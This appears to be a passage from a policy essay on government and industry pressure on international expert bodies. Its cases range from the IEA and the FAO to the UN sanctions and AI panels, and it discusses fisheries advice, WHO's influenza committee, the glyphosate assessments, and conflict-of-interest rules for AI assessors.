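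The United States demanded more in February 2026, when Wright told the agency's ministerial meeting that the agency had a year to abandon its support for net zero or risk losing American membership. Net zero is the goal of cutting greenhouse gas emissions until any that remain are offset. Wright promised to use "all the pressure we have", according to Reuters' *Europe Recommits to Net Zero Emissions Despite US Threat to Leave IEA* (2026). Ministers from France and the Netherlands played down the threat, and Birol declined to comment on the demand to remove the net-zero scenario.

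The meeting gave Wright part of what he wanted. Two years earlier, ministers had made the climate crisis the agency's top priority. This time they listed energy security, resilience, critical minerals and electricity systems, Giordano (2026) reported in *US succeeds in erasing climate from global energy body's priorities*. Ministers also failed to agree on a joint communiqué, for the first time since 2017 according to EnergyNow (2026), so the chair issued a summary instead. In that summary (IEA, 2026), "a large majority of Ministers" still stressed the transition to net zero. Because there was no consensus text, one government could not remove the majority's view, but that view did not become an agreed priority.

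On 23 September Wright repeated that the United States would either reform the agency or leave, adding that he strongly preferred reform, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026). Eight weeks later the agency published its 2026 outlook, which kept the net-zero scenario. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, also reports a new variant in which governments respond more strongly to the energy crisis around the Strait of Hormuz, and demand for oil and gas falls faster than in the main scenarios. An agency eager to please Wright would not have added this variant. In November 2026 the agency still listed the United States as a member, and Wright's deadline expires in February 2027.

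The amount of money at stake is unclear. Birol's 2024 letter put the American share at 14 per cent of the agency's expenses over ten years, including a regular contribution of $5.8 million in 2023. Reuters puts the payment at about $6 million out of a budget of $22 million, which is more than a quarter. The two probably use different totals. Either way, the other members could replace the money if they wanted to, but it would be harder to replace the world's largest oil producer in an agency that coordinates emergency oil stocks.

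### Pressure inside the building

Wright made his demands in public. At the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), former officials describe pressure that outsiders would not have seen.

In 2006 the FAO published *Livestock's Long Shadow*, which attributed about 18 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to livestock. In October 2023 some of the people who had written it told The Guardian that managers had punished them for it for years. *Ex-officials at UN farming body say work on methane emissions was censored* (The Guardian, 2023) reports allegations of censorship, sabotage and victimisation lasting more than a decade. The officials said that staff throughout the Rome headquarters felt pressure from governments that funded the FAO and favoured farming interests, while the organisation's leaders tried to suppress the officials' work. The newspaper spoke to twenty current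 and former officials, according to Common Dreams (2023), which also reported pressure from meat and dairy lobbyists.

Twenty sources is a lot for a story like this, and some had first-hand knowledge. But they spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't easily check what happened to each of them, and officials who thought the editing was fair had little reason to call a journalist. Managers in any large organisation cut drafts, move staff and turn down travel requests. An official whose report has just made enemies may mistake such a decision for punishment, though it may also be punishment.

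In a 2023 report, the FAO put livestock emissions at 6.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 12 per cent of the global total for 2015, according to a summary by UC Davis. The fall from 18 per cent looks suspicious beside the officials' account, but better data and methods could also have produced it. The result also depends heavily on what the analysts count. The animals and their manure account for only 7.2 per cent of global emissions, and the rest of the 12 comes from the wider supply chain. An organisation that wanted a smaller number could put the 7.2 in the headline and the 12 in a table without falsifying anything.

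The FAO kept publishing on the subject, so the officials' complaint is that the work became harder, not that it was banned. This kind of pressure affects employees more than volunteers. A GPAI expert with a university post can ignore an unfriendly secretariat, but the OECD official who drafts the expert's report depends on the OECD for a career. Since the merger, that official has written the first version of the border-control report.

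### Closing a panel and leaving one

Russia ended a UN expert panel by vetoing the renewal of its mandate. The Security Council had created the panel in 2009 to help monitor sanctions on North Korea, and the Secretary-General appointed its eight members, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The mandate needed regular renewal. On 28 March 2024 thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to extend it for another year, as the Associated Press (2024) reported, and China abstained.

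Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea weeks after the panel said it was investigating reports of arms transfers between Moscow and Pyongyang (Bottollier-Depois, 2024, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions*). Russia argued that the panel concentrated on "trivial matters". The United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain called the veto an attempt to silence independent investigations (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, 2024, *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal*).

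The timing supports the five governments' account, but they were Russia's opponents, and Russia may have had a broader aim. CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) describes the vote as arguably the third step in a systematic effort to undermine the sanctions regime that Russia had once supported. On that view, the panel would have been at risk even without examining Russian arms deals.

The effect of the panel's closure is clearer than the motive. The sanctions stayed in force, but the panel's mandate expired at the end of April and its reports stopped. In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team, which published a report on military cooperation between Russia and North Korea the following May. But these monitors work for governments hostile to North Korea, and Russia can dismiss their findings more easily than those of a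 panel it helped to create.

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so two votes against the UN Panel could not defeat 117 in favour. In the Security Council, a single veto closed the Council's panel despite thirteen votes in favour. That panel's end date mattered as much as the veto, because a state with a veto can close a panel by blocking its renewal. If a mandate has no end date, the veto can only block a decision to close the panel.

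The merged GPAI has no end date, so no single member can close it by refusing to renew it. Its expert network may be easier to close. An OECD committee used to renew ONE AI's mandate every year. If that practice continues and the committee decides by consensus, a single government could block the renewal.

A state can also leave a body without closing it. On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered American departments to stop participating in and funding 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). The list includes the IPCC and the UN climate convention (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*, 2026). The administration called the organisations wasteful, ineffective and harmful.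 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the review of other organisations was continuing (Dawn, *Trump pulls US out of dozens of international organisations*, 2026).

An order covering 66 bodies is hard to read as punishment for any one report, although the administration was known to be hostile to climate science. The IPCC mainly loses money, since it depends partly on voluntary contributions. American scientists can still take part if observer organisations nominate them. The IPCC also loses one of the most active delegations at its approval sessions, so the next summaries could be easier to approve.

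That may be why Wright would rather reform the IEA than leave it. A government that threatens to leave has the staff's attention and can still object to a scenario or a sentence, which it could not do after leaving. It can also repeat the threat every year without giving anything up. If the United States does leave, the IEA will lose income but also its main reason for keeping Washington happy. The remaining danger is that analysts elsewhere might soften findings to keep their own organizations from losing a member.

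### Counting the cases nobody heard about

Russia cast its veto in an open meeting, and Wright announced his threats to reporters. But according to CBS News, the Watson memo became public because the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained it through a freedom of information request. The FAO story depended on twenty people being willing to talk. Any list of known cases is therefore likely to underrepresent appointments and staff decisions.

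A list of publicly reported cases can mislead. Suppose that over twenty years governments pressured the staff of international bodies forty times and closed two panels by veto. If journalists learned of both vetoes but only one in twenty staff cases, the public would hear of two cases of each kind and might think them equally common.

Some panels have angered governments without coming to harm. The scientists who traced banned CFC-11 emissions to eastern Asia in 2018 still assess the ozone layer. The UN Panel published its preliminary report less than five months after the United States voted against its members. The IPCC's central finding became firmer after Watson left. Governments may still have tried to interfere in these cases, and self-censorship could have softened other findings, but the examples show that an angry government often fails to steer experts or doesn't try.

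Better records could settle some of these cases. For Watson, the State Department's internal papers from before and after February 2001 would show whether officials already wanted a new chair when the memo arrived. The IEA could publish the date its modellers began work on the Current Policies Scenario, along with the minutes of its discussions with member governments. At the FAO, successive drafts and their editing instructions would show whether managers treated livestock reports more harshly than reports on other subjects, such as soil. For the UN Panel, researchers would need the long list of candidates, their marks, and any letters from governments about them.

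Single cases cannot show how often governments steer experts. Researchers need a full set of panels or experts, including the uneventful ones. The Security Council's sanctions panels would suit this purpose, because the Council records every vote and publishes most of the reports. Researchers could list each renewal decision, note whether the panel's latest report had accused a permanent member or one of its close partners, and compare how often the Council renewed, weakened or ended mandates after reports with and without such accusations. The sample would be small, and a panel can be reluctant to accuse a permanent member in the first place.

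ONE AI could provide a larger sample. Hundreds of experts hold one-year appointments under its terms, and the secretariat tracks who attends. Researchers could ask outsiders who don't know which experts stayed on to rate how awkward each expert's contributions were for a member government. They could then compare experts with similar attendance. If those who had raised awkward findings left more often, absence from meetings could not explain the difference. The OECD would have to share the attendance records and the groups' papers in confidence, because its rules keep both from the public.

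## Do experts lose influence if they stay outside governments?

A network that governments did not host would escape most of the pressure that fell on the IPCC, the IEA and the FAO. People who want governments to take part reply that nobody in power would read its reports. The best precedent for their view is the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a panel of six scientists that advised on climate change from 1986 until the IPCC eclipsed it.

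### Six advisers without a budget

The group came out of an October 1985 meeting in Villach, Austria, sponsored by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council of Scientific Unions. Scientists attending in a personal capacity agreed that the first half of the 21st century could bring a greater rise in global temperature than any in human history. They wanted a small task force that would, if necessary, get governments to consider a treaty. In July 1986 each sponsor named two experts to the group.

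Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, describes how poorly the sponsors had equipped the group. Its six members had no money and no defined list of questions. They did not have to report to governments or even to the sponsors' governing bodies, and one observer compared them to private consultants to the heads of the three organisations. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and one of the six, recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle". Pearce and Mahony (2023) also call it underfunded and arguably too far from the policy process to be effective. Agrawala had worked for the IPCC in the mid-1990s and may have been inclined to favour it, but Bolin had no such reason to criticise his own group.

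Another member, Gordon Goodman, found money at the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in late 1987. The participants proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade and sea level rise to 20 to 50 millimetres per decade. Agrawala objects that the science could not support a single limit for every ecosystem and economy, and that deciding how much change is tolerable is a value judgement. Many of the six advisers had little to do with these proposals, but they let a more activist circle, which included the physicist Michael Oppenheimer, use their group's name.

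In June 1988 a conference in Toronto called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Agrawala, quoted on the blog All Our Yesterdays, later called this "the beginning of the end" for the group because many official members then dropped out. The group last met in 1990. The workshop papers came out the same year, when the IPCC's first report was getting the attention. The International Science Council, the successor to one of the sponsors, describes the group more favourably, as an antecedent of the IPCC that produced several reports on policy.

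The absence of governments is probably not the only reason for this outcome. Six busy people with no budget and no agreed task would likely have struggled even if ministers had taken part.

### Who wanted governments in

Governments had just signed a convention on the ozone layer, and Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's director, wanted one on climate. He wrote to the US secretary of state, George Shultz, and American agencies argued through 1986 about how to reply. The Energy Department rejected the Villach findings because government officials had not prepared them. Agrawala suspects that rivalry was also a motive. The department had its own climate assessment, which competed with the international one for the same scientists, and its officials had tried to promote it at Villach without much success.

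The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the disputed science first. All of them could accept an intergovernmental assessment, which would put officials in charge, take time, and draw other countries closer to a treaty. The Americans also did not want Tolba to dominate climate talks as he had the ozone talks. By June 1987 WMO's executive council had asked for an "intergovernmental mechanism", and the IPCC first met in November 1988 with Bolin as its chair.

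| Who | What they wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Tolba | A quick treaty on the ozone model | A treaty in 1992, after the UN General Assembly had taken over the talks |
| US Energy Department | Government experts in any assessment | An official process, but with an independent scientist as chair |
| White House | Time before any costly policy | Two years, and then a report that made a treaty more likely |
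| Environmental Protection Agency and State Department | Agreed science as a step towards a treaty | Both |
| Developing countries | A part in the assessment | Seats and travel money, but little data on their own regions |
| Activist scientists | A treaty and firm limits | The treaty without their limits |

Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, thinks the United States probably wanted more control over any decision to act. An American official chaired the IPCC's working group on policy responses, and the United States reportedly used the position to argue that its domestic efforts were working and further action was not urgent. Skodvin adds that the arrangement may also have protected the scientists. Governments had no other forum for negotiating about climate, and the policy group let them do so away from the people assessing the physics.

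Oppenheimer, in *How the IPCC Got Started*, calls American support for the IPCC a miscalculation by the Reagan administration. In this account, officials expected most scientists to take years to reach a conclusion and then to express it in language nobody could follow. But in 1990 the IPCC's scientists concluded that, without new policies, the world would probably warm faster than at any time in the past 10,000 years.

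Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the treaty talks, told Agrawala that the IPCC had educated many government officials about climate change, which made them willing to negotiate. He said the treaty would "definitely not" have been possible without the panel. Ripert had chaired one of the IPCC's committees and was not a neutral judge, but few people were better placed to see what influenced the delegates.

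Representation was a large part of the argument for the new design. Bolin told a sceptical colleague that many developing countries did not trust assessments made without their own scientists and policymakers. The number of non-OECD countries at IPCC plenaries rose from 14 in 1988 to 48 in 1990 and 98 in 1995, and almost half of the panel's annual trust fund paid for their experts' travel. Even so, Brazil and Mexico were suspicious of the IPCC in 1990 and helped move the treaty negotiations to the General Assembly, where developing countries had more influence.

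Insiders could also be late. In 1994 Raúl Estrada, Ripert's successor, complained in public that the IPCC had postponed a workshop from April to October, although the negotiators needed its results in August. The IPCC later introduced short technical papers, which took about six months. They drew only on an assessment that governments had already approved, so they didn't need another line-by-line session. An outside group could have published faster, but it would have had no particular obligation to work for Estrada.

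The outside activists may have had more influence than the IPCC's replacement of their group suggests. Oppenheimer once said that the 1987 workshops led to the Toronto conference, which led to the IPCC. Agrawala checked the dates and found that WMO's council had acted before any of these meetings. But Oppenheimer also reports a letter from Bill Nitze, a State Department official, saying that the activists had played a significant role, since the US government saw the panel partly as a way to stop them from controlling the agenda. The workshops cannot have caused a decision made before them, but they could have helped to create the panel by giving the US government another reason to support it in the year and a half before it met.

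The ozone assessments are the usual counterexample, because governments acted on them without approving the text. Agrawala doubts that the same approach would have worked for climate. Energy is central to every economy in a way that CFCs were not, and a coalition of influential governments already wanted an ozone treaty, but no such coalition yet existed for climate. Many governments now treat AI as central to their economies, so an AI panel probably can't count on the ozone approach working either.

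### Inside and ignored

The International Whaling Commission's scientific committee gives its advice directly to the governments that set the rules. After those governments voted in 1982 to ban commercial whaling, the committee spent more than eight years working out how to set safe catches if whaling ever resumed. Under its Revised Management Procedure, nobody could hunt a population that had fallen below 54 per cent of its natural size, and catches would be low enough to let populations recover to more than 70 per cent. The committee's roughly one hundred members backed the procedure unanimously.

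At a meeting in Kyoto in May 1993, the commission declined to adopt it. Philip Hammond, a British expert on whale populations, resigned as the committee's chairman but stayed on as a member. In his resignation letter, quoted in The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, he complained that governments had treated the committee's unanimous recommendations "with contempt". The committee's business had taken up over a third of his working hours that year, which he felt unable to go on justifying to his employer.

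Hammond blamed politics. The United States, Britain and Australia led an anti-whaling majority that wanted to extend the ban no matter how healthy the stocks were. Hammond pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have ended the ban, because governments would still have had to agree on humane killing and on observers for the whaling fleets.

A letter to the same newspaper, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, defended the majority, asking whether Hammond expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the commission. It also argued that the committee had computer simulations of sustainable whaling but had not yet persuaded anyone outside the committee. A more basic point in the majority's favour is that a government can accept the scientists' calculation of how many whales people could safely kill and still think that people should kill none.

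A year later, the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted the procedure as the main scientific part of a future whaling scheme. It also reaffirmed that nobody should use the procedure until governments had agreed on the rest of the scheme, including inspection. This condition was more than a delaying tactic, because governments had learned that the Soviet Union had hidden large catches, including blue whales, and a method of setting quotas is less safe if countries lie about how many whales they kill. But in 2003, ten years after Hammond's resignation, the commission was still refusing to set commercial catch limits.

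The scientists had a formal place in the organisation and could state their findings freely, and nobody had edited their work or dismissed them. But the governments did not use the procedure for the purpose the scientists had designed it for.

### Tuna quotas above the scientists' advice

Governments were stricter than the scientists' procedure required in whaling, but much laxer than scientists advised in the Atlantic tuna fishery. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch limits on the advice of its own scientists. For bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and the Mediterranean, the scientists recommended a maximum of 15,000 tonnes a year. Governments nevertheless agreed a plan that began at 29,500 tonnes in 2007, according to Greenpeace's *Game over*.

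The governments revised the plan in Marrakech in November 2008. By then the scientists were recommending between 8,500 and 15,000 tonnes, as EUobserver's *Tuna campaigners blame EU for unsustainable quota* (2008) reported, and the American delegation pressed for the upper figure. They settled on 22,000 tonnes for 2009, 47 per cent above the top of the scientists' range. This was still a 30 per cent cut over two years, as EUbusiness reported.

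| Year | Quota under the earlier plan (tonnes) | Quota after Marrakech (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 28,500 | Unchanged |
| 2009 | 27,500 | 22,000 |
| 2010 | 25,500 | 19,950 |
| 2011 | None given | 18,500, subject to a new stock assessment |

Boats were also catching far more than these quotas allowed. A panel of three experts, appointed by ICCAT to review its performance, estimated the 2007 catch at up to 60,000 tonnes, about double the legal limit and four times what the scientists had advised. The panel said the fishery's management was widely regarded as "an international disgrace" (ENN, *Collapsing fishery gets tuna commission a blast from own review*). Brian MacKenzie, a Danish fisheries scientist, said filling the new quota would mean catching practically every adult bluefin in the region (The Christian Science Monitor, *New bluefin catch rule riles scientists*).

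The fishery did not collapse. At a meeting in Agadir four years later, governments kept the quotas within the scientists' advice and won praise even from conservationists, according to Mission Blue's *ICCAT Follows Scientific Advice and Adopts Measures to Conserve Iconic Atlantic Bluefin*. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Independent Review Calls for Improved Management of Atlantic Tunas and Sharks* (2016) reports that a second review that year found improved management, above all for eastern bluefin. Pew, which campaigns for stricter limits, attributes the rise in bluefin numbers to several years of science-based quotas.

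The improvement was uneven. In 2014 governments raised quotas, including a 14 per cent increase for the smaller western stock, and the Pew Charitable Trusts accused them of ignoring the scientists again (*ICCAT Ignores Science and Increases Quota for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna*). Three years later governments set the western quota at 2,350 tonnes a year. Scientists had said the quota would have to be 1,000 tonnes or less for the stock to keep growing, according to Pew's *Backsliding by ICCAT Jeopardizes Future of Atlantic Fisheries* (2017).

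Governments overrode ICCAT's scientists in 2008 and listened to them in 2012, but the scientists had the same official standing in both years, so their place inside the organisation can't explain the change. The embarrassing review, the campaigners and American pressure are all possible explanations. Publicity may have mattered more than procedure, since ICCAT concedes that it had no formal mechanism for following up the first review and that a working group went through the recommendations without considering each one systematically.

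The scientists also gave their advice as a number. Governments still ignored the advice, but they risked bad publicity because any journalist could compare 15,000 with 22,000 and write a headline.

### What governments have done with AI assessments

GPAI's experts had plenty of government backing but produced few results, which a Brookings commentary attributes partly to the misunderstanding about their mission. The commentary calls the partnership's growth from 15 to 29 members its most demonstrable success, but that is a diplomatic achievement, and GPAI's purpose was to provide expert advice.

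ONE AI worked with the same host and many of the same governments, and they used its work, such as the definition of AI. So the presence of governments can't explain the difference between the two networks. ONE AI's experts were answering questions that officials already needed answered. The UN's radiation committee is in a similar position. Velasco and colleagues note that it can't set rules and depends on others to act, but the International Atomic Energy Agency draws on its evaluations when writing safety standards, because the agency needs to know how much harm a dose of radiation does.

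Governments could use or ignore the border-control report, whoever published it. An official deciding next month whether to buy the face-recognition system would want its error rates, even from a university group with no government ties. A minister who had just signed the contract might ignore them, even from the minister's own nominee at the OECD.

The Safety Report has reached governments. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) announces the second edition, summarises its findings, and names Liming Zhu of Australia's national science agency as the country's representative on its advisory panel. The department draws the general lesson that developers, researchers and policymakers should adopt appropriate risk management, but it does not attribute any Australian decision to the report. This is good evidence that officials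 read and circulated the report, but weaker evidence that it changed what they did.

The Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, so governments would find it hard to disobey it. ICCAT's scientists gave a catch limit in tonnes, and anyone could see whether governments had kept to it. If an assessment finds that AI may be used in cyberattacks, a government can spend more on cyber defence, regulate AI developers or do nothing without contradicting the finding.

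The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* has a similar limit but got much more publicity at its launch. *'The science is here'*, from UN News, quotes the Secretary-General, António Guterres, as saying, "We can no longer say we did not know." Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said the report gave decision-makers a shared scientific language. Both remarks express the hopes of the organisation that commissioned the report, published by its own news service. The panel was due to present its findings to governments in Geneva a few days later, on 6 and 7 July, so it has a guaranteed audience, which the six climate advisers never had.

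The findings could be useful to governments. One is that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, which bears on whether a smaller country should build its own. Another is that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. But governments took almost two years to sign a treaty after the IPCC's first report, and in December 2026 the panel's report was only five months old.

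Experts can also have influence that doesn't show up in laws and summit texts. Agrawala separates an assessment's reports from the process of producing them, and governments' final decisions from the negotiations that lead to them. By 1997 the IPCC had affected few final decisions. Its reports had mattered occasionally, mostly by raising and sustaining concern, but the steady contact between scientists and negotiators had mattered more. If AI assessments work the same way, Zhu's conversations with Australian officials could matter more than any citation, and a search of legislation for the report's title would miss them.

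A citation can also overstate a report's influence. A ministry that has already decided to regulate AI developers will readily cite an international report in support. Agrawala's check on the origins of the IPCC works here too. If the ministry's first draft is older than the report, the report did not cause the draft, though it may have helped keep it from being dropped.

### What comparison would settle it

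The Advisory Group is well known among students of climate politics largely because the IPCC replaced it, so explanations of the IPCC have to cover it. Other groups have been mostly forgotten, though at least one seems to have been influential. Agrawala mentions only in passing that WMO set up expert panels on climate change in 1974 and 1975, the second at the General Assembly's request. Skodvin describes a 1977 report, apparently by the second panel, that led WMO to call the first World Climate Conference.

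Most forgotten groups were probably unsuccessful, though, and leaving them out would make outside groups look more influential than they were. If historians know of ten outside groups that changed policy and one that failed, outsiders appear to succeed 91 per cent of the time. If ninety more failed and nobody wrote about them, the true figure is about 10 per cent. Intergovernmental bodies are less likely to disappear from the record. ICCAT, for example, survived its disgrace and published notes on it.

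Researchers would therefore need to include expert groups regardless of how they turned out. They could take every international scientific group founded to work on an environmental problem between, say, 1970 and 2000, and record its budget, its size, whether governments had a formal role, and whether a coalition of governments already wanted action. They could then test whether groups with a government role had more influence than groups without one that had similar budgets and worked on similarly contentious problems. Unless budgets were matched, the comparison would mostly show that a six-person group with no budget has less influence than the IPCC.

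Fisheries would allow a sharper test, because both the advice and the decision are numbers. Some commissions rely on scientists from their member governments, while others employ their own staff or get advice from outside institutes. Researchers could divide each year's quota by the scientists' recommended maximum. A ratio of 1 or less means that governments kept to the advice; the Marrakech quota's ratio is 1.47. If the ratios were consistently higher for outside advisers than for government scientists, among stocks in similar condition, the case for bringing governments in would be much stronger. Researchers would also need to check the advice itself, since insiders who recommended whatever governments were likely to accept would also have low ratios.

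For AI, comparing the influence of the Safety Report and the UN Panel would reveal little about the effect of staying outside governments, because Bengio leads or helps to lead both and governments are involved in each. A better comparison would need an assessment without government involvement, such as the one NeurIPS could run if it took up the proposal to find consensus on AI policy. Before each report came out, researchers could ask officials in a dozen or so countries to write down, in confidence, what they intended to do about particular risks. A year later, the researchers could see which plans had changed and ask the officials why. The UN Panel has to report every year, so the exercise could start with its next summary.

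## Can a panel be independent of the companies it assesses?

Companies can influence a panel in three ways, even though they have no vote in a plenary and cannot veto a report. Some of the panel's experts may work for a company or own shares in it. The people who fund the panel, or its members' research, may owe their wealth to the industry under review. A company may also hold evidence that nobody else has, such as the results of its own safety tests, and decide how much of it to release. Conflict-of-interest rules usually cover experts' jobs and holdings, sometimes cover funders, and rarely cover companies' control over evidence.

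Health agencies have dealt with all three longer than AI panels have, because drug and pesticide makers run or fund many of the studies of their own products.

### The influenza committee whose names WHO withheld

In spring 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus spread around the world. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, called together an emergency committee of outside experts, and on 11 June, after taking its advice, she declared a pandemic. Vaccine makers stood to gain because the declaration triggered contracts that some governments had signed. WHO kept the members' names secret while the committee was working, to protect them from outside pressure.

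The flu pandemic proved milder than many governments had prepared for, and people began to ask who had advised WHO. In *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (2010), an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, Cohen and Carter examined WHO's 2004 guidance on vaccines and antiviral drugs, which told governments that planned to use antivirals to stockpile them in advance. Experts who wrote parts of it had taken money from Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, or from GlaxoSmithKline, which makes its rival Relenza. The experts had declared these payments in journal articles. WHO had also collected declarations of interest, but it did not publish them and refused the journalists' request to see them.

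Chan replied, "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making." Cohen and Carter had documented payments and secrecy, but they had not shown that the payments changed the advice. An expert with no company ties might also have recommended stockpiles, since nobody can make millions of doses in the first weeks of an outbreak.

WHO published the names in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. An external review committee under Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported the following May. It found no evidence of malfeasance, and no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. Five committee members and one adviser had declared possible conflicts, and WHO had judged none of them serious enough to exclude anyone. But the reviewers criticised WHO for dealing with the conflicts too slowly and for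 lacking robust, open procedures. WHO normally withheld experts' names only until the end of a short meeting. The reviewers thought this practice a poor fit for a committee that served for many months, and said it had fed suspicions that WHO had something to hide. (WHO had convened the reviewers too, so a determined sceptic could have dismissed them on the same grounds.)

The review dealt with people, but the evidence on Tamiflu raised a separate problem that no rule about committee members would have solved, because Roche held the full trial reports. A 2003 analysis had pooled ten Roche trials, eight of them unpublished, and concluded that the drug reduced complications and hospital admissions. Frederick Hayden, who co-wrote that analysis, also wrote the section on antivirals in WHO's 2004 guidance. Reviewers from Cochrane, a network that summarises medical research, spent years asking Roche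 for the full reports and received them in 2013. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, and found no reliable evidence that it kept people out of hospital. By then Britain alone had spent £424 million on the drug.

The full reports did not end the argument. A year later, Dobson, Whitley and colleagues reanalysed Roche's trials in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* and did find fewer hospital admissions among people with confirmed influenza. A foundation that had received a Roche grant paid for the work, and one of its authors, Arnold Monto, had sat on WHO's emergency committee. But by then each side could examine the data the other relied on, which had been impossible when governments bought their stockpiles.

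### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Two expert groups assessed glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, within fourteen months. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), WHO's cancer agency, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 the Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues, which WHO runs with the FAO, concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet.

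The groups answered different questions. IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, and its assessment included farm workers who spray the product. The joint meeting assesses the risk from residues in food. Both conclusions could therefore be right, as WHO said. The joint meeting also conceded that it could not exclude cancer in mice at very high doses.

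But the difference in mandates does not fully explain the disagreement. In November 2015 the European Food Safety Authority asked a question much closer to IARC's and decided that glyphosate was unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard. Like the joint meeting, it had studied manufacturers' unpublished tests. It also assessed the pure chemical, while IARC considered studies of the products farmers use.

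| | IARC, 2015 | Joint Meeting, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can glyphosate cause cancer? | Do residues in food pose a risk? |
| Evidence | Published studies and public government documents | Published studies and manufacturers' confidential reports |
| Conflict rules | Experts with a conflict may advise but not write the evaluation or vote | Experts declare interests to WHO, whose staff decide who takes part |
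| Main criticism | It left out relevant unpublished data | Its chair held a post at an institute that Monsanto helped to fund |

IARC's rule against unpublished evidence lets any outsider check what its panels relied on, but it also excludes results that have not come out yet. Kelland's Reuters article *Cancer agency left in the dark over glyphosate evidence* (2017) reported that Aaron Blair, the American epidemiologist who chaired the working group that assessed glyphosate, knew of unpublished results from a large government study of farm workers. Those results showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer at issue. They were published later that year by Andreotti, Koutros and colleagues, who had followed 54,251 pesticide applicators, more than four fifths of whom had used glyphosate, and found no significant association with the disease. Public agencies ran that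 study, so here the rule excluded independent data as well as the companies' data.

The joint meeting saw more evidence, but the public could not check all of it. Benbrook (2019) compared IARC's evidence on genetic damage with that of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which, like the joint meeting, uses manufacturers' reports. About 70 per cent of the published studies that IARC relied on found damage, against 1 per cent of the manufacturers' unpublished ones. The difference could be because companies design or report tests in their own favour, because journals prefer positive results, or because the published studies tested different products. Benbrook disclosed having worked as a paid expert for people suing Monsanto.

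Both groups also faced complaints about their experts' possible conflicts of interest. Days after the joint meeting ended, The Guardian reported that the meeting's chair, Alan Boobis, was vice-president of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute. The institute had received $500,000 from Monsanto in 2012 and a similar sum from the pesticide industry's trade association. Boobis was unpaid and did not regard the post as a conflict. At IARC, the statistician Christopher Portier advised the working group as an invited specialist, without a vote, and soon afterwards became a paid consultant to lawyers suing Monsanto. Rules about industry money would have covered Boobis's post but not Portier's consulting, even though people can also profit from finding a product dangerous.

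### Company ties on the UN Panel

The four UN Panel members who Oweke says work at large US technology firms all hold senior research jobs there. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce.

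The number of panel members with industry ties depends on which ties are counted. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian state-owned bank that builds its own AI models, and Román Orús co-founded the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business but now directs a laboratory in China. Four more members run or helped to found smaller technology businesses. Including them brings the total to eleven of the forty, though their ties differ widely, from a university professor with a start-up in Pretoria to a research director at Meta.

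A panel member's employer may also have a stake in its competitors. Microsoft, Google and Salesforce have all invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI. A Microsoft employee who helps assess OpenAI is therefore assessing one of their employer's investments, while a Meta employee who does so is assessing a rival.

Panel members receive no pay from the UN for this work, a UN official told reporters, according to Citizen Portal's account of the briefing. That removes one incentive to please the UN. It also means that when a company's employee serves, the company pays their salary and in effect lends the Panel an expert's time.

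The UN General Assembly resolution that founded the Panel required candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep doing so. No more than two members may share an affiliation. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish the declarations, and it does not specify who reads them or when a member must leave a discussion. The limit on affiliations prevents any single company from dominating, but it would allow two employees from each of twenty companies to fill every seat.

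Members also sign an undertaking not to seek or accept instructions from any government "or other source" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). This guards against instructions from a member's employer, but a member who owns shares in the company or hopes for promotion can favour it without being told to.

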